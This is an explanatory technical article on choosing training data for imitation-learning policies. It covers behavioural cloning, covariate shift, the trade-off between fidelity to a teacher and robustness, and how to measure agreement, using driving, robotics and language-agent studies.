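# Choosing training data for policies that imitate a teacher: fidelity versus robustness

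## What an imitating policy learns from its training data

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by copying examples of behaviour. Engineers use it when a behaviour is easier to demonstrate than to specify. For example, nobody has a satisfactory formula for good driving, but many people can drive, and a car can record what they do. Engineers use such recordings to train a *policy*, a rule that takes in the current situation and returns an action or a probability for each available action. In current work the policy is nearly always a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters (its internal numbers) until its actions resemble the recorded ones.

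The *teacher* supplies the actions, and the *student* is the policy that copies them. Much of the literature calls them "expert" and "learner". Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, allows the teacher to be a person at the controls, a scripted controller or an already trained policy. The word "expert" overstates the skill of some of these teachers. Human demonstrators overshoot turns and hesitate, as Santana points out, and a student that copies them perfectly will do the same.

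Suppose a small network, the policy, learns to steer a car by copying a skilled driver. Ten times a second it receives a camera image and the car's speed and returns a steering angle. An *environment* is one setting in which the policy acts, here a particular stretch of road with its bends, weather and traffic. A *state* is everything the policy can condition on at one decision, here the latest image and the speed. The car's position in the lane is part of the state only to the extent that the image shows it.

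Over many drives, a skilled driver's car is often in the middle of the lane on a straight road and rarely half a metre from the kerb and pointing at it. How often each state occurs is described by the *distribution of states* that a policy visits. This distribution depends on the policy as well as on the roads, so a nervous beginner on the same street would produce a different one.

### The behavioural cloning objective

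The simplest way to train the student is to record the teacher driving and then treat the recording as an ordinary supervised learning problem, with states as inputs and the teacher's actions as correct answers. This is *behavioural cloning*. In Santana's formulation, lightly relabelled, training looks for the parameters

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim p_T}\big[\ell(a,f(s,\theta))\big]\;\approx\;\arg\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell\big(a_j,f(s_j,\theta)\big).$$

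Here $s$ is a state, $a$ is the action the teacher took in it, and $f(s,\theta)$ is the output of a student with parameters $\theta$. The loss $\ell$ measures how far that output is from the teacher's action. It might be the squared difference for a steering angle, and for a choice among separate actions it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the teacher's choice. The expectation on the left is over $p_T$, the distribution of state-action pairs that the teacher produces. Nobody knows $p_T$ exactly, so training uses the right-hand side, which is an average over the $M$ recorded pairs.

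So the average is over recorded moments, and each situation counts in proportion to the time the teacher spent in it. Roads and manoeuvres are not weighted separately, and situations that never occurred have no weight.

This can happen even when the data are collected carefully. In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, Kieto (2026) trained a compact policy to copy the autopilot of CARLA, an open driving simulator, and designed the collection procedure to balance left turns, right turns and straight crossings. Most of the 448 recordings lasted about 30 seconds, but a car spends most of that time approaching and leaving the junction. When Kieto cut the recordings into the five-frame windows that the loss averages over, 89 per cent of the windows showed straight driving. Error on right turns stayed at roughly twice the error on straights throughout training. On Kieto's validation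 figures for the released policy, doubling the right-turn error would raise the overall average by only about 8 per cent, so training puts little pressure on the policy to reduce it.

### Which environments, and whose actions

The formula above hides where the recorded states come from. Writing that out gives

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{e\sim p}\;\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_e^{\beta}}\;\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim \pi_T(\cdot\mid s)}\big[\ell(a,f(s,\theta))\big].$$

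Here $p$ is the share of the data that comes from each environment $e$, $\beta$ is whoever acts during data collection, and $d_e^{\beta}$ is the distribution of states that $\beta$ visits in environment $e$. The teacher, $\pi_T$, supplies the target action in each of those states.

In behavioural cloning, $\beta$ and $\pi_T$ are the same policy, so the skilled driver both reaches the states and labels them. The mathematics doesn't require this, and the student could instead steer while the driver watches and labels each state with the right steering angle. Data is *off-policy* when the teacher's actions reach the states and *on-policy* when the student's own actions do. The best-known procedure for collecting on-policy data is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which alternates between letting the student act and asking the teacher to label the states it reached.

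The person who assembles the data therefore makes two choices, and can change either without changing the other. Taking the skilled driver to a mountain pass adds hairpins to the data but no mistakes, since the driver takes every hairpin well. Letting the student drive on the home street adds mistakes while the roads stay the same. Weighting some records more heavily than others can shift both distributions without any new collection, but Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) observe in *Physical AI* that weighting data sources cannot make up for behaviour that the records lack.

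Missing states and imbalanced environments are both old problems in training data. ALVINN, a neural network that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University around 1990, learned in about five minutes by watching a person drive. Pomerleau described both problems in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. The human driver kept to the middle of the road, so the network never saw how to get back there. A long straight stretch also filled the training set with near-identical images, so the network would "forget" curves and learn to steer straight ahead.

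Pomerleau addressed them somewhat separately. Software shifted each camera image sideways by up to 1.75 metres in either direction to make 14 extra views with adjusted steering angles, and a buffer of 200 scenes kept older road types in the training data. A later paper on ALVINN, *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving*, reports that a typical four-minute training run still included few if any passing cars, and that the network could drive erratically as a result when one appeared.

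Changing $\beta$ is difficult in practice because someone has to specify what the teacher would have done. Changing $p$ often avoids this difficulty. A recording of a human drive doesn't show what the driver would have done in a state the drive never reached. *Lao Siji* (2026), a project that adapts an existing driver-assistance model to simulated scenes, notes that in such a state the log describes a different position and time, and its training recipe takes only the car's sideways position in the lane from the log there. The problem mostly disappears when the teacher is a program. In *InfraVLA* (2026), a study of robot navigation, a path-planning algorithm supplies the way back to the route in simulation, but a human operator would have to do it on a real robot.

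### Covariate shift

Suppose the student in the running example comes out of a bend with the car pointing one degree too far to the left. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car drifts sideways by about a quarter of a metre every second. After two seconds it is half a metre off centre, where the skilled driver never drove, so the camera shows the road from an angle that is not in the training data.

The training objective did not determine how the network should respond to this image, because no term in the average involved it. Networks do generalize, so the steering angle it returns may still be a good one. But most training images that look anything like this one were paired with an angle near zero, and if the student holds the wheel straight, the car keeps drifting and the next image is even less like the training data.

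This is an example of *covariate shift*, a difference between the states in the training data and the states the student encounters when it acts. A policy can cause this shift because its errors affect its later inputs, whereas an ordinary image classifier that mislabels one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next. The policy's errors can therefore compound, and in the worst case they grow much faster than the length of the drive.

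Recent driving models show the effect of covariate shift. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested six leading models on simple turns at junctions. Four of them had scores on a benchmark whose test views all lie on or near a human's recorded path, and these planned the turn successfully in 86 to 95 per cent of cases. When all six drove in photorealistic simulators, they completed 36 per cent of turns on average, even under a more lenient rule. The two tests used different scenes and simulators, so covariate shift may not explain the whole gap. A comparison within one model comes closer to isolating it. Given positions from the human log, the model planned to leave a one-metre corridor around the human's path on 2 to 3 per cent of frames inside a junction. When it drove on from states it had reached by itself, it did so on 12 per cent.

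The shift can also come from a change in the environment. If the student meets snow, or a car with heavier steering, its states will differ from the training states even if it has copied the driver perfectly. Agrawal, Jain and Alvi (2025), in *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning*, observe that standard methods assume the environment responds to actions the same way after training as before. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, treat shift caused by the policy and shift caused by an uncertain environment as separate problems with separate remedies. The distinction matters for data collection because on-policy data gathered on dry roads will not include driving in snow.

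*Coverage* is the extent to which the training data include the states the student will meet. A student can evidently manage with incomplete coverage when the task is easy enough. Kieto's policy trained only on the autopilot's driving, with no recovery recordings, and in Kieto's runs it drove for hours without a collision and sometimes returned to the road after leaving it. Kieto did not log these observations as measurements, and the conditions were easy, with no other traffic and lane positions supplied from the simulator's own map. The data also contained some small corrections, because each recording began off position by up to 25 centimetres and three degrees.

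### Fidelity and robustness

*Fidelity* is how closely the student's choices agree with the teacher's on a named set of states. The student of the skilled driver may match the driver almost exactly in the middle of the lane and hardly at all near the kerb, so a single figure for agreement means little unless we know which states it was measured on. We also distinguish *familiar-task fidelity*, which is agreement on environments like those in training, from *unseen-task fidelity*, which is agreement on environments held out from training.

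*Robustness* is how little the student's task success falls when environments or states differ from those in training. A student can be robust without much fidelity, for instance by passing a parked van on a wider line than the driver would have taken. A policy that fails everywhere also shows no fall in success, so the size of the fall has to be reported together with the level of success under ordinary conditions.

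In practice, a policy can be faithful to its teacher without being robust. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a steering policy at comma.ai, a driver-assistance company. One learned from states that human drivers had reached. The other two learned from states they reached themselves in a simulator, with targets from a model that was given the human driver's position a few seconds later.

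| Training states | Error on held-out human driving | Settled into the lane | Completed a lane change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached by human drivers | 0.361 | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 |
| Reached by the student, images reprojected from recordings | 0.369 | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 |
| Reached by the student, images from a learned simulator | 0.394 | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 |

The version with the highest fidelity on human-reached states was by far the worst driver, and its advantage in average error was only between 2 and 8 per cent. Training on unusual states may reduce fidelity even less than these figures suggest, because the on-policy versions also had to learn from artificial images, which could account for some of their extra error.

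Many common tests would miss this. *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning* (2025) found that starting states vary extremely little in several popular benchmark tasks, including CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Hopper (a one-legged robot). A student can therefore score well on these tasks mostly by repeating the same behaviour.

Training data that concentrate on ordinary driving may give close agreement with the teacher on ordinary roads. Data that include unusual roads and recoveries may help elsewhere but reduce that agreement, since a small network has limited capacity and every training run has a budget. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) evidently expected this trade-off in *ChauffeurNet*. They added artificially disturbed drives to about 60 days of human driving and gave each disturbed example a tenth of the normal weight, so that the policy would not learn a tendency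 to swerve.

The results are stronger evidence that adding disturbed drives improves recovery than that it makes imitation less accurate. Plain cloning recovered from none of 20 off-centre starts, while a version that differed only in adding the disturbed drives recovered from about half. The best model recovered from all 20 but had a higher error than plain cloning on ordinary human driving. It also trained with extra penalties for collisions and for leaving the road, so it is unclear how much of the higher error came from the disturbed drives.

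Extra variety in the training data does not always make a policy more robust. In the LaWanle experiments, Gao and colleagues pushed a car off its line at junctions and trained their policy on the car's return to it. The policy then handled 23 of 27 such pushes, while a control trained equally long without the new data handled 14. The policy had learned to undo the push, but it did not improve on any of three benchmarks of turns it drove unaided. On one of them, its completion rate was about 17 percentage points lower than the control's. Whether extra variety reduces fidelity and whether it improves robustness both have to be tested case by case.

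### Who faces the choice

This tradeoff is most visible in robotics, where demonstrations are expensive and an operator can spend an hour recording either another clean run or a recovery from an error. Gao and colleagues warn in the *Physical AI* survey that low imitation error does not guarantee success once a robot acts for itself. Their example is a slightly misaligned grasp, a small error that leads to unfamiliar observations.

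Other engineers use imitation to save computing time. A planner that searches thousands of possible paths may choose well but too slowly, so they train a fast network to reproduce its choices. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) traces this use in robotics. Unlike a human teacher, the planner doesn't tire, and engineers can query it in almost any state they can simulate. They should therefore be able to get good coverage, but they still have to decide which states to prioritize because the student's capacity is limited.

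The teacher may also use information that the student lacks. In *DriveZero* (2026), the teacher is a driving policy that learned by trial and error with privileged access to the simulated world, while the student has only cameras. If the teacher brakes for a cyclist whom no camera can see, the student cannot learn to do the same from more data of the same kind.

The third group trains small language models on recordings of a larger model's work so that they can act as agents, for example by typing commands into a terminal to fix a software fault. The environment is the task instance, and the state is the task description plus the whole history so far, including the student's own earlier commands. A car that drifts and then recentres is back in a familiar state, but a mistyped command and its error message stay in the agent's state for as long as they remain in its context. A strong teacher's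 recordings may contain few histories like that.

How closely a student copies its teacher is also an uncertain sign of how well it will perform. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) compared students trained on recordings from several larger models. Recordings from DeepSeek-V3.2 were the hardest to imitate, with a training loss of 0.183, but produced the best performance on tasks. Recordings from Qwen3.5-Plus and Claude Opus 4.6 left a loss of 0.063 and gave weaker results. The losses were measured on different teachers' text, and some text is more predictable, so the comparison does not show that copying any one teacher less closely would help. But choosing among these teachers by lowest training loss would have produced a weaker student.

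## Deciding what to measure before choosing data

Comparing two training sets requires a measure of how closely each resulting student copies the teacher. The common measures can rank the same two students in opposite orders, so the choice of measure can determine which training set looks better.

### Share of identical actions

The simplest measure is the share of states in which student and teacher choose the same action. For policies that return probabilities, the usual version compares their most probable actions. On $n$ states, with $\pi_S$ for the student,

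$$\text{agreement}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Big\{\arg\max_a \pi_T(a\mid s_i)=\arg\max_a \pi_S(a\mid s_i)\Big\},$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the two choices coincide and 0 otherwise. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, use this measure for *distillation*, which means training one network to match another's outputs.

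Agreement gives no credit for valid alternatives. A software agent can open a file from a menu or by clicking its icon, but a recording contains only one of these. *GUI-Libra* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, works out how much this matters. Let $M$ be the student's agreement with the recorded actions on the recorded states, and let $\eta$ be the average probability it gives to actions that are correct but differ from the recorded ones. An episode lasts at most $H$ steps. $C$ is the largest ratio between how often the student visits a state and how often that state occurs in the recordings. If the student never leaves the recorded states, and every failed episode contains at least one incorrect action, then

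$$\text{success rate}\;\ge\;1-H\,C\,(1-M-\eta).$$

The bracket is the student's chance of a wrong action on a recorded state. $C$ scales that chance up for states the student visits unusually often, and $H$ adds it up over the episode. With ten steps, $C=1$ and 90 per cent agreement, the lower bound on success is zero if every disagreement is an error. At the same agreement rate, the bound is 90 per cent if nine in ten disagreements are valid alternatives. The bound also assumes that the student stays within the recorded states, which covariate shift makes doubtful.

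Two policies can also agree simply because both are good. Stanton and colleagues imagine three independently trained models that are right on 55, 75 and 95 per cent of test cases. The first and third can agree on at most 60 per cent of cases, while the second and third must agree on at least 70 per cent. To control for this, they train a second student by the same procedure from an unrelated teacher. In their image experiments, these control students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as well as its own student did.

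### Squared action error

A policy's steering angle will rarely match the teacher's exactly, so the natural measure is the average squared difference between the two angles. This measure penalizes small errors less than large ones.

But the prediction that minimizes squared error is the teacher's *average* action. Suppose the skilled driver passes a parked van on the left half of the time and on the right the other half. The average action is to drive into the van. A student that always passes on the left has twice the squared error of a student that hits the van.

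Squared error also doesn't account for the consequences of each error. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, studied robot arms that stack cubes, turn taps and hammer nails. An arm can usually recover from a small error while reaching across the table, but the same error during the alignment just before a grasp can ruin the attempt. In simulated cube stacking, a cloned policy's errors tended to be larger in the states where errors did the most harm. Averaging over all states hides this, since errors in most states do little harm.

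### Forward and reverse KL

When both policies return probabilities, we can compare the whole distributions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is an average log ratio of two distributions, and it depends on which of them supplies the weights:

$$\text{forward KL}=\sum_a \pi_T(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi_T(a\mid s)}{\pi_S(a\mid s)},\qquad \text{reverse KL}=\sum_a \pi_S(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi_S(a\mid s)}{\pi_T(a\mid s)}.$$

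Here is the van again, with invented probabilities for a teacher and two students.

| | Pass left | Pass right | Drive straight on | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | – | – |
| Student A | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| Student B | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.20 | 0.56 |

Both students have the same most probable action as the teacher, so the share of identical actions does not distinguish them. Forward KL favours student A, which drives at the van about one time in three, while reverse KL favours student B, which is safe but almost never passes on the right.

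Forward and reverse KL weight errors differently. As *E²-OPSD* (2026) explains, forward KL grows without limit as the student's probability for something the teacher does approaches zero. It penalizes the student much less for putting probability on actions the teacher avoids. Reverse KL has the opposite pattern. According to *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026), training with forward KL therefore pushes a student to cover everything the teacher might do, which can spread a small student too thinly, while reverse KL pushes it to concentrate on one likely option.

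Neither can be computed exactly from a human driver's recordings, which contain one action per state and no probabilities. What remains computable is the student's average negative log probability for the recorded actions, which is the usual cloning loss. In expectation,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_T}\big[-\log\pi_S(a\mid s)\big]=\text{forward KL}+\text{entropy of }\pi_T(\cdot\mid s).$$

The entropy measures how unpredictable the teacher is, and no student can reduce it, so the training losses in the terminal-agent comparison were not comparable across teachers.

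These measures pose a further problem for language-model agents, because training code usually averages them over tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces one at a time. In *MAGA* (2026), which trained one interface agent from three specialist teachers, the action made up only 4 to 7 per cent of the tokens in a response, and the rest was reasoning. A token average for such an agent mostly measures how well it copies the teacher's reasoning text. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) calls next-token agreement a local notion of fidelity and compares complete responses instead.

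### One student, several fidelities

All of these measures are averages over states, so the same student can get different results on different sets of states. Suppose the steering student agrees with the driver to within one degree in 98 per cent of states where the car is centred on a familiar road, and in 60 per cent of states where it is off centre. On mountain roads, which were absent from training, it agrees in 80 per cent of centred states and 40 per cent of off-centre ones.

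| Roads | Who reached the states | Share of states centred | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Driver | 99% | 97.6% |
| Familiar | Student | 80% | 90.4% |
| Mountain | Driver | 99% | 79.6% |
| Mountain | Student | 50% | 60.0% |

These numbers are invented, but one should expect gaps like these. The first row is the easiest to measure because the recordings already contain the teacher's answers, and most validation losses approximate it. Adding recoveries to the training data would improve this row the least.

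### Two conflicts that are easy to confuse

Suppose that adding mountain roads to the training data lowers the student's agreement with the driver on the home street but raises it on mountain roads. Familiar-task fidelity then conflicts with unseen-task fidelity. Both measure how well the student copies the teacher, and they can conflict even if the teacher is flawless.

Fidelity can also conflict with task success. A student may come to agree with its teacher more often on a fixed set of states but complete fewer tasks. This can happen if the teacher makes mistakes, or if the student gains agreement in states that don't affect task success and loses it in states that do.

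Stanton and colleagues found both in a single experiment on image classifiers. We can compare a classifier to a policy by treating an image as a state, the label as an action and accuracy as success. The comparison is loose, since a classifier's answers don't affect its next input and the test images resembled the original training images. The experiment used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs of 100 kinds of object. The teacher and student had the same network design, and the student learned only from the teacher's output probabilities. The researchers then added up to 50,000 images from a generative network to the student's training set.

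As the training set grew, the student's agreement with the teacher on the training images fell to about 95 per cent. Its agreement on the test images rose but stayed below 80 per cent, while its test accuracy fell.

Accuracy fell because the student trained on the smaller set had been more accurate than its teacher. A perfect copy would have had the teacher's accuracy, so the student lost its advantage as it copied the teacher more closely. When Stanton and colleagues replaced the teacher with an ensemble of three networks, which was more accurate than the student, adding generated images again raised agreement, and this time accuracy rose slightly too.

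This suggests asking whether the teacher is better at the task than the student would be without imitating it. If it isn't, higher fidelity is a doubtful goal for anyone who cares only about success.

However, agreeing more with a better teacher does not guarantee that a student will be more accurate. Stanton and colleagues trained ensembles on half of the CIFAR-100 training images. Students that learned from the ensemble's outputs on the other half agreed with it more on test images than students that learned from its outputs on the half it was trained on, but they were less accurate. The highest agreement was only around 85 per cent, and Stanton and colleagues conclude that fidelity had not improved enough to give students the ensemble's accuracy.

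Low agreement doesn't always mean the data is wrong. A teacher is *realizable* if some setting of the student's parameters can reproduce its behaviour exactly, which is always the case when the two have the same design. But students trained from random starting parameters often failed to match such a teacher even on their own training images. In a test with a smaller network, students that started 37.5 per cent of the way from random parameters to the teacher's reached nearly 100 per cent agreement on the training images, while those that started 25 per cent of the way or less stayed well below that. Someone who sees poor agreement on held-out states should therefore check the training states first. If agreement is poor there too, more varied data may make the optimization even harder.

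How much distillation improves accuracy depends on the amount of data. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) gave students varying fractions of the teacher's training set and compared each distilled student with a twin that learned from the correct labels. With a tenth of the CIFAR-100 data, the twin reached 35 per cent accuracy and the distilled student did 25 points better, but with all the data the gap was 2 points. Across dataset sizes, the students that gained most over their twins in agreement with the teacher also gained most in accuracy, although agreement never reached 100 per cent. Lanzillotta and colleagues present this as revising Stanton's conclusions.

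I think the two studies are easier to reconcile than that suggests. A student trained on a tenth of the data is much weaker on its own than a teacher trained on all of it, so it is in the same position as the student of Stanton's ensemble. The correlation also doesn't show that copying caused the gain, because a student that becomes much more accurate will tend to agree more with an accurate teacher, whatever it learned from.

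Comparing teacher and student is only a rough guide, as another experiment by Lanzillotta and colleagues shows. On photographs of cars, their teacher was right 55 per cent of the time and a student trained on labels 70 per cent, yet a student distilled from the teacher reached 74 per cent. On food photographs, the largest of the six collections they tried, a student distilled from a weaker teacher reached only 75 per cent, against 82 per cent for one trained on labels. Part of the benefit of distillation seems to come from the teacher's full probabilities, which carry information about which classes resemble each other. Replacing them with single labels reduced the gains. A human demonstrator who supplies one action per state doesn't provide this information.

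Fidelity can also matter for its own sake. Stanton and colleagues found that among students distilled from ensembles, the most faithful student was always the best calibrated, meaning that its confidence best matched its accuracy. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that keeping the teacher's task score should not be the default evidence of successful distillation, because a student can do so and still lose the teacher's refusal behaviour or privacy protections.

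### Agreement and success in language-model agents

Agents have the feedback that classifiers lack. *MAGA* compared a trained student's actions on 900 single-step tasks with those of three teachers, which specialized in mobile, desktop and web interfaces. Each domain supplied 300 tasks. The student matched the domain's own teacher in 61.5 per cent of cases, and another domain's teacher but not the domain's own in 14.8 per cent. It matched no teacher and was wrong in 20.6 per cent, and matched no teacher but was correct in 3.0 per cent.

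So about one in eight of the actions that matched no teacher were right. That is probably an underestimate, because the evaluator checked each action against a single reference and would have marked a different valid route as an error. The figures also depend on the matching threshold. Two clicks matched if they landed within 0.07 normalized screen units of each other, and a stricter threshold would have lowered agreement even if the student had not changed.

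The larger of the two students in *MAGA* completed slightly more whole tasks than its teachers on desktop (nine more out of 369) and web (three more out of 140), and slightly fewer on mobile. Margins this small are weak evidence that the student surpassed its teachers. Its training also went beyond pure imitation, because it used reference actions to decide which responses needed correcting.

In *Learning to Act with Task Progress*, Gan (2026) trained small language models on 200 demonstrations from a larger model in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as heating a cup and putting it on a table. Some of the small models also learned to name the current stage of the task: finding the object, processing it or delivering it. As a control, Gan shuffled these stage labels among the training records and left the actions unchanged.

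A student with correct labels matched a reference action in 48.4 per cent of decisions, and one with shuffled labels did so in 49.1 per cent. When they acted for themselves on 116 familiar tasks, the first completed 55.2 per cent and the second 31.0 per cent. Agreement with the reference was therefore slightly higher for the student whose success rate was 24 percentage points lower. This comparison comes from a single training run, and the reference was a rule-based expert, so agreement with it is not quite fidelity to the teacher.

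The results on 134 unseen tasks suggest where such differences come from. Students with correct stage labels completed 67.7 per cent of the tasks, students that learned from actions alone completed 48.0 per cent, and the teacher completed 88.1 per cent. Gan looked at heating tasks in which both kinds of student had already picked up the right object. The students with stage labels went on to heat it in 49 of 52 cases, and the others in 28. Every attempt at heating succeeded, so much of the gap depended on whether the student moved on to the next stage. Average agreement weights that decision the same as any other step. With 404 demonstrations instead of 200, both kinds of student completed 72.4 per cent of the unseen tasks.

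Agreement can still help predict live success. *OpenCUA* (2025), a project on open computer-use agents, found a clear positive correlation between correctness on individual recorded steps and success on live tasks with a limit of 15 steps. Its offline test allows several correct actions per step. By the reasoning in *GUI-Libra*, both features help because accepting several actions leaves fewer valid ones uncounted and the step limit gives errors less time to accumulate. Offline scores can also understate live performance. *UItron* (2025) reports that the same agent completes more tasks live than offline, since one mismatched step fails an entire recorded task while a live agent can often recover.

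### A minimal measurement plan

The first step, before collecting any training data, is to set aside whole environments, such as complete roads for the steering student or complete projects for a software agent. Holding out random frames from the training drives is not enough, because each one has a near-identical neighbour in the training set. It helps to hold out two groups of environments, one for choosing between data sets and one for the final result.

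The student should then run complete episodes in both familiar and held-out environments. Error on recorded states can't replace these episodes, and in robot experiments it correlated only weakly with performance. The teacher should attempt the same tasks where possible, since its success rate helps show whether copying it more closely is worthwhile. To fill in the second and fourth rows of the table of roads above, the evaluator can ask the teacher what it would have done in a sample of the states the student reached. This is easy if the teacher is a program. A human teacher may be able to answer for only a few hundred states, which is still enough to reveal a gap of ten points.

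Next, the disagreements need grading by consequence. Ciftci and colleagues do this by training an adversary that adds small errors to a robot's actions in order to make it fail. They score a state by

$$\text{criticality}(s)=\max_{\delta\in\Delta}Q(s,a_T+\delta)-Q(s,a_T),$$

where $a_T$ is the teacher's action, $\Delta$ is the set of permitted small errors and $Q$ is a learned estimate that is higher when failure is more likely. As a check on the scores, they gave critical states more weight in training. Average success on four simulated tasks rose from 48.5 to 61.5 per cent. Weighting states by how close the gripper was to the object, which sounds sensible, cut it to 2 per cent. Intuition about which moments matter is evidently a poor substitute for testing. The drawback is that the adversary needs live practice, with the failures that this involves.

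An engineer who can reset the environment to a chosen state can run a simpler test. The engineer executes the student's action once, hands control to the teacher, and checks whether the task succeeds as often as when the teacher acts throughout. If it does, the student's action was either a valid alternative or a recoverable mistake. A skilled teacher may recover from mistakes that the student could not, so it is worth repeating the test with the student left in control.

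Finally, each data set needs several training runs with different random seeds. Gan used three. With 200 demonstrations, the success rate on unseen tasks had a standard deviation of 12 points for students trained on actions alone, and the advantage of stage labels ranged from 10 to 30 points depending on the seed. The number of test tasks also matters. At a success rate near 70 per cent, 134 independent tasks give a standard error of about 4 points, so a 3-point difference between two data sets is weak evidence that one is better.

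Testing only the last checkpoint of a training run can be misleading. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) cloned a simulated walking robot under nearly ideal conditions, with plentiful data and a realizable teacher. The cloning loss fell smoothly, but a single training update sometimes made the difference between a good walker and a bad one. Keeping a running average of the parameters removed most of these swings with almost no extra computation. Without averaging, a comparison between two data sets may reflect little more than when each training run stopped.

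## Finding out whether fidelity and robustness conflict in a given case

Suppose that adding mountain roads to the training data lowers the steering student's agreement with the driver on the home street. Mountain roads don't make this drop inevitable. The driver can handle both, so at least one policy, the driver's own, matches the driver on both. If the student doesn't learn such a policy, the right response depends on what is preventing it.

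A conflict between fidelity and robustness has four common causes. The student may have too little capacity to represent the teacher's behaviour in both settings. The budget may cover too few demonstrations to teach both well. The teacher may act on information that the student never receives, or the teacher's labels may be inconsistent or wrong in some states. More mountain drives would help if the problem is a shortage of data, but they would do little for a student that is too small and could do harm if the driver's labels there are bad.

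### Too little capacity

Suppose the teacher's action is 0 in common environments and 1 in rare ones, and the student must output the same number everywhere. Let $\lambda$ be the *mixing share*, here the fraction of the training data from rare environments. Minimizing squared error on this data sets the student's output to the average label, $\lambda$. The squared error is then $\lambda^2$ in common environments and $(1-\lambda)^2$ in rare ones.

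Suppose that rare environments make up 10 per cent of deployment.

| Mixing share $\lambda$ | Error, common | Error, rare | Average at deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A mixing share of 0.1 gives the lowest average error, and 0.5 gives the lowest worst-case error, which is the larger of the common and rare errors. Moving from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the rare error by more than two thirds, but it makes the common error 25 times as large and nearly triples the average.

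If rare environments make up a fraction $q$ of deployment, the average error is

$$(1-q)\lambda^2+q(1-\lambda)^2=q(1-q)+(\lambda-q)^2.$$

The term $q(1-q)$ is the error due to having only one number, and no choice of data reduces it. The term $(\lambda-q)^2$ is the error added by training on a different mix from the one at deployment. Because this term is a square, small departures from the deployment mix add little error. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.01 to the average error and reduces the rare error by 0.17.

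Lower worst-case error doesn't guarantee that the student succeeds more often. If 0 means "don't brake" and 1 means "brake hard", a student that always outputs 0.5 may fail in both kinds of environment.

If the student can see which kind of environment it is in and has a separate number for each, training sets the numbers to 0 and 1, and both errors are zero for any mixing share $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1. The conflict disappears without any change to the data.

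### Too few demonstrations

Suppose instead that the student can represent the teacher exactly in both kinds of environment, but the budget covers only 1,000 demonstrations. When the teacher is realizable in this way, an earlier result, restated in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025), bounds the error of cloning by a constant divided by the number of recorded episodes. As an illustration, let the error in each kind of environment be 10 divided by the number of demonstrations of that kind, and assume that demonstrations of one kind teach the student nothing about the other. Rare cases are again 10 per cent of deployment.

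| Rare demonstrations out of 1,000 | Error, common | Error, rare | Average at deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.011 | 0.100 | 0.020 |
| 250 | 0.013 | 0.040 | 0.016 |
| 500 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

The trade-off remains, because each rare demonstration takes the place of a common one. But matching the proportions at deployment no longer gives even the lowest average error, because the student learns much less from the 900th common demonstration than from the 101st rare one. The average error is lowest when the two kinds are in proportion to the square roots of their shares at deployment, here one rare demonstration for every three common ones. An equal split has the same average error as the proportional split and a fifth of its error on the rare kind.

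This conflict fades as the budget grows. With 10,000 demonstrations, every error in the table would be a tenth as large, so the choice of split would hardly matter. But in the one-number example, increasing the budget to 10,000 demonstrations would not change the errors.

The assumption that training on one kind of environment doesn't help with the other is pessimistic. A student that learns to follow lane markings round a hairpin has probably learned something about following them on ordinary streets. When the environments have that much in common, rare demonstrations may lower both errors.

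### When no student matches the teacher

A learning problem is *misspecified* when no setting of the student's parameters reproduces the teacher's behaviour. Rohatgi and colleagues give limited capacity and hidden information as typical causes. In such cases, cloning can fail to find the best available student even with unlimited data.

To make this precise, let $D$ be the squared Hellinger distance between the episodes that two policies produce. It is 0 if they produce every possible episode equally often, and 2 if they have no episode in common. Rohatgi and colleagues ask how small a factor $C_{\mathrm{apx}}$ a training method can guarantee in

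$$D(\pi_S,\pi_T)\;\le\;C_{\mathrm{apx}}\cdot\min_{\theta}D(\pi_{\theta},\pi_T)+\varepsilon(n).$$

The minimum is the error of the best student of the given design, and $\varepsilon(n)$ shrinks to zero as the number of recorded episodes $n$ grows. If a task scores each episode between 0 and 1, the student's average score is at most $\sqrt{D}$ below the teacher's. If the best student has $D=0.0001$, it loses at most one percentage point. But if $C_{\mathrm{apx}}$ is 100, the student that training actually produces is only guaranteed to lose at most ten percentage points.

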